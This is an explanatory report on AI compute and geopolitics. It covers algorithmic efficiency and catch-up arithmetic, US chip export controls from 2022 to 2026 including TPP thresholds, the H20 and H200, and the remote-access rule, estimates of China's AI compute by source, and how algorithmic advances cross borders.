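Developers don't share all their methods. Suppose the leader's algorithms improve 3× a year, but the follower's improve only 2× because the leader withholds some methods. The gap in effective compute then grows by half each year even if neither country buys a chip, and the follower needs 3.3 years instead of 2.1 to reach the leader's starting level. Pilz and colleagues add that some large companies design their own chips and probably pay less for them than outside customers do.

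*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimated that shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it studied, while individual developers differed by as much as 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Some developers therefore had a lot of know-how that others lacked, but the developer with the most chips is not necessarily the one that has it. That know-how may not stay secret for long either. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably, and published its weights and details of its training. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of US policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, called OpenAI's advantage "short-lived".

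A country can also use models that others trained, by downloading their weights, stealing them or buying access over the internet. Bought access is the least secure, because the owner can refuse certain uses or cut it off. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an online discussion, suggested that China and several other countries could steal the first models that outperform almost all humans nearly as soon as those models exist, but conceded that these countries would probably still lack the compute to run enough copies to compete.

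### Why efficiency may make chips more valuable

DeepSeek's R1 cost users about 4% as much as OpenAI's o1, and many commentators concluded that AI would now need fewer chips. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the efficiency gains made restrictions on chip exports more important.

In Amodei's example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If someone finds a method that doubles efficiency, reaching 40% costs only $5 million. But a company that had planned to spend $10 million still spends at least that much, and on this curve $10 million now buys a model that would solve about 46%. Amodei expected companies to put all the savings into smarter models and to keep raising their budgets, because more intelligence is worth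 so much.

Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips and thought only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting them too. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He saw DeepSeek's success as consistent with this because the company reportedly had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth roughly $1 billion. He guessed that the major American developers had only two to three times as many.

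On Amodei's figures, though, greater efficiency doesn't widen the gap. Doubling it adds about six points to everyone's score, and a country with ten times the compute is 20 points ahead both before and after. So the claim that chips matter more depends on later points being worth more than earlier ones. Amodei believes they are, since another tenfold increase might be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. He also thinks a temporary lead could become lasting if AI systems help build better ones.

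Amodei allowed for one exception. When developers begin a new kind of training, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brings large gains, so several companies can afford to be near the front. He thought reasoning models were at this stage when R1 appeared and that it would end as budgets grew. Rhodium Group notes that closed developers such as Anthropic, which Amodei runs, have a business interest in restricting Chinese rivals. That interest is a reason to check his argument but not enough to dismiss it.

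An Epoch AI essay published in the weeks after R1 reached a similar conclusion about spending by a different route. Some technology executives had cited the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. The essay calls this a poor guide because studies of modern energy use usually find that efficiency reduces consumption. It argues that the effect on spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it gets cheaper. If the price of AI services falls by a factor *k* and the elasticity is *σ*, spending on AI relative to everything else changes by a factor of *k*<sup>*σ*−1</sup>. When the price halves, relative spending rises by 41% if *σ* is 1.5 and falls by 29% if *σ* is 0.5.

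Spending on computing has both risen and fallen as computing got cheaper. Computing became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006. Spending on it rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, and then fell back. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, much as few people want a second phone. Spending on compute for AI, by contrast, has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce spending, but they may not have caused this rise, since investors might have spent more anyway.

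According to the essay, AI should escape saturation if it can replace human workers. Americans' pay is about 60% of GDP and spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6%, so hardware spending has room to grow a hundredfold. If AI stays close to today's chatbots instead, demand will level off and a country with modest compute could eventually meet most of it. The outcome also depends on the kind of algorithm. Distillation mostly produces an access effect, because it makes existing abilities cheaper, whereas the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model should also work at the largest scales and give companies a reason to train bigger models.

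### When a fixed capability is what matters

Amodei says he wants to prevent China from gaining military dominance, which depends on relative strength. A government may instead want to keep a rival from gaining a particular ability at all, such as help with making a biological weapon, and the leader's own progress doesn't help with that. In *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, Hampton (2025) uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, as a stand-in for a dangerous level, and thinks China might reach the equivalent within a few years through better algorithms alone. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after 2.1 years and with 10<sup>24</sup> after 4.2.

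The same arithmetic gives the delay from a chip restriction. At a catch-up rate of 3× a year, halving a follower's compute delays when it reaches a fixed level by ln 2 / ln 3 years, or about 7.6 months. At 60× a year, the delay is about two months. These are one-time delays, so a government that wants a longer one has to cut the follower's compute further.

Fogelson and colleagues accept that many developers with fixed budgets may eventually cross such thresholds, but point out that some dangers have no fixed threshold. The number of targets an attacker can hit at once grows with compute, and success against a defender who adapts depends on which side is stronger. Other dangers may need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar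 tools could help someone design a pathogen.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that as the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to control which systems exist and how they spread, so societies should also work on reducing the harm from capabilities that do spread. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. The leader's better models can help, for instance by finding software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. The advantage may matter less in biology, because an excellent protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse one.

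## What do compute export controls restrict?

US export controls restrict finished AI chips, the fast memory those chips use, the machines that make chips, and, since November 2026, the remote use of chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Exporters of a listed item must apply for a license, and the rules specify how BIS will review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses the license, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application separately.

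The controls are strictest for Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, since November 2023 exporters have also needed a license to supply companies headquartered in these places, even if the companies take delivery elsewhere.

### How a chip fits under a threshold

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

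TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*.

*M* is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. *b* is the number of bits in each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by *b* offsets this. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

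The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in October 2022. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it restricted a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips. Slower connections make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but good software can partly compensate, and DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s.

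In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed from the test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Baker McKenzie says the change was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Cutting a chip into quarters divides both its TPP and its area by four, so the density stays the same.

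A data-center chip has since needed a license if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside all three criteria. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, just under 2,400. It uses the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the computing units switched off. The idle area still counts in the density calculation, so the H20's density is only 2.9. The new test did not limit the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full connection speed.

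| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB per second) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The thresholds also did not account for a chip's memory speed, which is particularly important for AI, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

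BIS has considered controlling how chips work together. In 2023 it asked companies for designs that would let up to about 256 chips cooperate at full speed but slow their communication with any others to 1 gigabyte per second. With such chips, a buyer could train small and medium-sized models but would struggle to train the largest.

### Memory and chipmaking tools

A country that cannot buy advanced chips may try to make them, so the October 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking equipment. The restrictions apply to equipment for "advanced-node" chips, a term whose definition BIS updated in December 2024. According to Holland & Knight (2024), the term covers processors with three-dimensional transistors or a production process of 16/14 nanometers or less, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and the densest kinds of working memory.

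BIS introduced the 2022 controls quickly because it feared stockpiling. It later argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines. Machines delivered before a rule takes effect keep making chips afterwards, so the effect of restricting them depends on what the country has already installed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the restrictions in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering memory, tools and related software. The rule also extended US authority over goods made abroad. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, the United States claims control over foreign products made with American technology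 or software, even if they never enter the United States. This lets BIS regulate chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

The United States still needs its allies' cooperation to restrict exports of chipmaking tools. It accounts for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, while Europe and Japan account for 24% each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted sales to China, but historically less strictly than the United States.

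The December 2024 rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Chinese designers need this memory for their own AI chips. The limit applies to stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of area. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that HBM2, a standard then about eight years old, generally remains exportable, while later versions do not. They add that Chinese firms already make HBM2 and planned to ship the next major version, HBM3, by 2026.

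### Three tiers of countries

Until 2023 the chip controls mainly targeted China. The October 2023 rule required licenses to export chips to several dozen more countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. BIS set a presumption of approval for these licenses, unless the buyer's parent company was from an embargoed country.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it took effect on January 13, with compliance generally due from May 15. The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. License applications for embargoed countries and Macau still faced a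 presumption of denial. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in a middle tier that limited how much compute each could import.

The limit for each middle-tier country was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although data centers with special approval could go beyond it. At peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform the training computation for Grok 4 in about two months, so the limit would not have prevented a middle-tier country from training one such model. But all the country's companies, universities and public services would have had to share the same chips.

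Chip companies and US partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, which also removed a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 was legal to export under the published thresholds, but the US government can also tell a company directly that it needs a license. It told Nvidia this in April 2025, halting H20 sales to China. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December 2025 the government approved sales of the much faster H200 to selected customers in return for a 25% fee.

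The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added the new policy to the rules on January 15, 2026. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review when shipped from the United States to China or Macau. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

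To sell chips such as the H200 to China or Macau under case-by-case review, an exporter has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples before export. Chinese companies in other countries don't qualify for this review, so a Shanghai firm's foreign subsidiary would probably be refused an H200 even though a sale to the firm itself could be reviewed case by case.

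### Renting chips in other countries

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the export rules didn't apply because a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user. BIS had been asking since 2023 for advice on whether to regulate this kind of access.

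US policy changed course with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), or about 210 of Nvidia's newer B300s. At peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to train Grok 4.

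According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds up the compute in data centers that share resources, so splitting work between them doesn't avoid the limit. If a data center cannot provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

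WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of these restrictions, because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to remote access. The House had passed the bill, but it was not law when the rule came out.

The same rule requires licenses for five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes special terms for the United Arab Emirates.

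| Destination | License for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| Embargoed countries and Macau | Yes, normally refused; case-by-case for H200-class chips going from the United States to China or Macau |
| Other listed countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless only preapproved companies are involved |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for companies with US headquarters, whose suppliers must report to BIS |
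| Most other countries | No, but the limit on remote access applies |

Most of the former middle tier is therefore better off than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule, while Southeast Asian countries that host data centers face new paperwork. Israel can import chips more easily than it could have under that rule, but foundries now need a license to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli firms cannot qualify as authorized, so foundries can supply them with these chips without a license only if BIS has already approved them individually.

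Congress has considered further restrictions besides the remote-access bill. American Action Forum describes the Chip Security Act, which would require better tracking of exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking tools and press allies to adopt similar ones. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on the most advanced chips into law. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun.

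### What a fixed ceiling costs

In terms of the vintage model, a performance threshold keeps a country on an old generation of machines. Suppose a country can buy only chips from one particular year, while price-performance elsewhere improves by 1.3× a year. After four years, each unit of compute costs that country 1.3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.9 times as much as it costs at the frontier. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49× a year, it costs 4.9 times as much.

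| Years at the same vintage | Relative cost of compute at 1.3× a year | Relative cost at 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

If the ceiling never moves, the disadvantage keeps growing. If the government raises the ceiling every year so that the country always buys four-year-old designs, the cost ratio stays at 2.9. US policy has done neither consistently, since it lowered the ceiling in 2023 and raised it in 2026.

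At the 3× catch-up rate, a cost ratio of 2.9 delays a laboratory with the same budget as its rivals by about a year, and a ratio of 4.9 delays it by about 17 months.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the gap by comparing actual chips. The B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the United States in 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. After the government allowed exports of the H200, the gap shrank to 3.54 times. The gap is the same under the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP.

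The gap in TPP per dollar was much smaller, at 5.16× for the H20 and 2.57× for the H200, because slower chips also cost less. At the 1.4× annual improvement implied by price and speed trends, those gaps correspond to about five and three years of progress. The per-dollar figures better reflect what a restricted buyer pays for chips, but they leave out the cost of connecting, housing and powering more of them. A company would need about 24 H20s to match the peak speed of one B300.

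A rich country can also overcome a price disadvantage by spending more, as long as it can buy enough chips. A quantity limit, such as the 50% cap in the January 2026 rule, removes that option.

These estimates assume that the controls work and that no one else sells comparable chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so American exports would increase the number of good chips in China more than their quality. They cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027.

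They doubt that the gap will last, and cite Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery and know-how at home during the Industrial Revolution. The technology spread to the United States and continental Europe anyway, and Britain abolished the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century. But Samuel Slater helped bring cotton spinning to America by memorizing the designs, which an emigrant engineer could not do with a modern chip factory and its thousands of suppliers. The British case is therefore a better guide to how know-how spreads than to how long a chip shortage will last.

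## How is AI compute divided among countries?

About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% in all other countries combined. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calculates these shares from customs records and an estimate of the chips China makes for itself. Export controls help explain China's small share, but not why Europe, which can buy almost any chip, has so little compute.

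Researchers add up different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates that the world total is 17.1 million, having grown 3.3× a year since 2022, so any count soon goes out of date. The unit ignores memory, so an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 even though it may be better for running models that answer users.

### Hosted, owned and known chips

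A country's share of AI compute depends on whether researchers count the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own, or only the clusters they know about.

| What is counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that ended up in the country since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | about 11%, measured by power use |

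The cluster figures from Epoch AI depend on which sites researchers have found. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems. The fall from 15% to 10% therefore doesn't show by itself that China's share of compute shrank.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips are in other countries. The Chinese ownership figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures chips in gigawatts. This probably overstates China's share, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

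China publishes national totals for AI compute, but they are hard to compare with other figures. A Chinese official reported 2,592 exaFLOP per second at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). If the total counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, and if it counts 8-bit operations, about 1.3 million. The United States has no comparable official figure. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure and measure it by different standards, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

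### Where China's compute comes from

In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counted China's chips source by source in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This total is about an eighth of the world's compute and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

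In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated China's compute from its workloads instead. Chatbots, business software, surveillance systems and training runs seemed to need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming 20% utilization of the whole stock, this also implied a total of 2.8 million. The match is weaker support than it looks, because assuming 10% utilization would have given 5.6 million and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

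The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later put China's total at 4.6 million and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The breakdown below is for roughly the end of 2025 and combines the work of several teams.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
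| Chips made in China | about 700,000 | not estimated |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1 million | not estimated |

Estimates of China's legal purchases are the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. About 1.5 million H20s provided nearly half of the legally purchased compute. Both the United States and China now limit these purchases. China began restricting H20 imports when the United States lifted its own restriction on the chip in July 2025. It has also in effect blocked the H200 to push companies toward domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

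Epoch AI's numbers imply that legal imports and domestic production together came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Subtracting the 460,000 legal imports leaves roughly 700,000 for domestic chips. Huawei's shipments are consistent with this. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the more advanced 910C. At about three quarters of an H100 each, those 910Cs alone come to about half a million H100-equivalents.

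### What limits Chinese chip production

Huawei may make 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about a million combined, and the chip designer Cambricon 300,000, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia that year.

One cause is that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, gets working chips from an estimated 26% of its most advanced production, compared with 90% at TSMC. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites these figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. SMIC therefore has to start about 3.5 times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones. SemiAnalysis attributes the poor yields to an immature process, export controls,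 and the difficulty of making very large chips.

High-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit. CXMT, China's main producer of working memory, has begun making HBM3, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's domestic suppliers can provide in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3× to 9×. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap of about a hundredfold, so without foreign memory Huawei's compute output would be around 1% of Nvidia's that year. If Huawei obtained ten times its domestic memory supply from abroad, its compute output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

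### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In a November 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world.

Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images to estimate roughly how much power a site's buildings could use, based on the number and size of their cooling towers. This works because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the method gave 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them in operation. The researchers compared this estimate with the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). They looked for parked cars and the colored blur that spinning fans leave in an image to tell whether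 a building was running.

They then estimated from Huawei's sales that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs inside, allowing for the delay between selling a chip and installing it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* converts these to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a power draw of 170 megawatts and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. The power estimate is better supported than the chip estimate because the cooling equipment, unlike the chips, is visible from above.

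| Date | H100-equivalents at Horinger |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 |

The largest data center in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Horinger reached that size two years later. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as their Chinese rivals, which could explain a factor of 2.5 in the fourteenfold gap between Horinger and Colossus 2. The rest comes from size. Although there is enough electricity for much bigger buildings, Huawei makes too few chips to fill them.

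Horinger has less than 2% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China has, so it is a poor guide to the country's total. China has 52 AI computing centers with more than 10,000 chips each, according to 24 Chasa. More large sites are on the way, including one in Inner Mongolia where DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei chips to serve users (TechNode, 2026).

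### Rented and diverted chips

Rented chips made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, their share was a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Developers need large clusters to train leading models, and domestic chips are mostly in smaller ones. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative. In April, before it rebuilt its model, it had estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of all compute.

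Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor account for roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Tracked capacity in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Before the new US rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress expected China's rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

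Diversion means that chips reach China in breach of the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found reported cases that add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Many of these are allegations untested in court, but most diversion probably goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of it, with a range of 10% to 80%, and combined the result with an estimate of the resale market inside China. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the compute located in China. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 falls within Epoch AI's range. At the top of that range, 1.6 million, diverted chips would make up most of China's compute.

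### How much the controls explain

Spending alone could explain much of the gap between American and Chinese compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected about $764 billion of spending on AI infrastructure and related investment by five American technology companies in 2026, against $102 billion by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The Chinese companies' spending is 13% of the American companies', and China's share of compute (10%) is 14% of the American share (72%). These percentages are close partly by coincidence, because the spending covers one year while the compute comes from several years of chips, and American companies also build abroad.

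But spending is low partly because of the controls, and there are signs that the largest Chinese companies would buy much more if they could. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ChinaTalk, which would have added about as much compute as all the chips China rents. The US government returned the applications without a decision. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere recently sold for $2.8 million in China, Tom's Hardware reports. That buyers will pay nearly five times the normal price suggests that money is not the only limit.

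Smaller developers have less to spend on compute, and China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that the Chinese government also allocated chips inefficiently among companies, which wastes some of the country's compute. China has an advantage in energy, however. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan.

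One way to estimate how much compute China would have without export controls is to start from unmet demand. The Financial Times put China's 2026 supply at up to 3.5 million AI chips and demand at well over 5 million. Meeting that demand would take at least 40% more chips, and compute would rise by more than that if the extra chips were Nvidia's best. This method could overestimate demand, because companies may order more than they need when they expect a shortage.

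Others have modeled particular policies. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress calculated that with no exports and no diversion, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. ChinaTalk estimated that each tenth of China's rented compute blocked by the new rental rule would put the total size of China's large clusters a little over a month behind by the end of 2028. These models compare future policies, and none estimates how much compute China would have today if the United States had never restricted chip exports.

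Any such estimate also has to account for how the controls affect Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and the bank UBS expects domestic firms to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028. Without controls, Nvidia would probably have won some of those sales. The Institute for Progress argues that American exports would add to China's total compute instead of replacing domestic chips, because Beijing reserves part of the market for Chinese suppliers. This argument seems right while demand exceeds supply, but it would be less convincing if the shortage ended.

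### Countries that can buy chips freely

Access to chips isn't enough to give a region a large share of the world's AI compute. Europe has a large, rich economy and faces few restrictions on chips, yet all its major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Europe 2031's forecast assumes that Europe will have around 5% of the world's compute in 2031. China already has about twice that share, despite strict chip controls.

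Reliable figures for the Gulf states and India are scarce. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks countries by compute, and articles based on it give 23 million H100-equivalents for the United Arab Emirates, over 7 million for Saudi Arabia and 1.2 million for India. The ranking gives the United States 39.7 million, more than twice Stanford's estimate of the world's installed total, so it must include planned data centers. Its Gulf figures are therefore not counts of running chips, though they may indicate those countries' ambitions.

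Most countries have almost no AI compute. If the 18% of compute outside the United States and China were divided equally among the other 190 or so countries, each would have about 0.1% of the world total. Most of that 18% is in Europe, the Gulf, Japan and Southeast Asia, so a typical country has far less than 0.1%.

Compute is scarce in these countries mainly because few companies there can pay for it or have enough customers to justify it. The big American cloud companies can spread the cost of a data center over users around the world. American projects also move faster than those in most other countries, Carnegie finds, although grids, permits and local opposition are beginning to slow them. Governments have tried to make up for the shortage with "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments that governments outside the United States support in the national interest. Sales to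 these projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of the projects, according to Epoch AI.

Hosting a foreign company's data center brings a country construction work, rent, tax revenue and some experience running large facilities. The government also gains legal authority over the building and could inspect it or shut it down. But the owner and its tenants decide who uses the chips, and they keep the models trained there and the knowledge of how to train them. Most customs-based estimates would count chips in Johor's data centers as Malaysia's, even if every user is in China.

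A host country can also lose tenants because of decisions made elsewhere. Nvidia has told cloud companies that at least 51% of their services under new agreements must go to non-Chinese firms, and one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough such clients outside the United States. Bloomberg reported that Asia had more data center capacity than it could fill after the new rental rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Too few local companies had the money or the need to rent the spare chips.

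## How do algorithmic advances cross borders?

Developers in a country with little compute can get the results of AI research done elsewhere by reading published papers, running published code, hiring researchers from abroad, or working out a method themselves. They can also download a model's weights, train their own model on its answers (distillation), or steal a company's secrets. A paper gives them a method, while open weights and distillation also give them some of the results of computation that somebody else paid for, even if their country cannot import chips.

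### Methods and finished results

Suppose a laboratory has 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute a year, and a foreign company publishes a method that makes training three times as efficient. The laboratory can now train a model that would have taken 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the old method. But if the company used the new method in a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the laboratory would need 100 years to repeat that run. If the company also publishes the weights, the laboratory can download the finished model without repeating the run.

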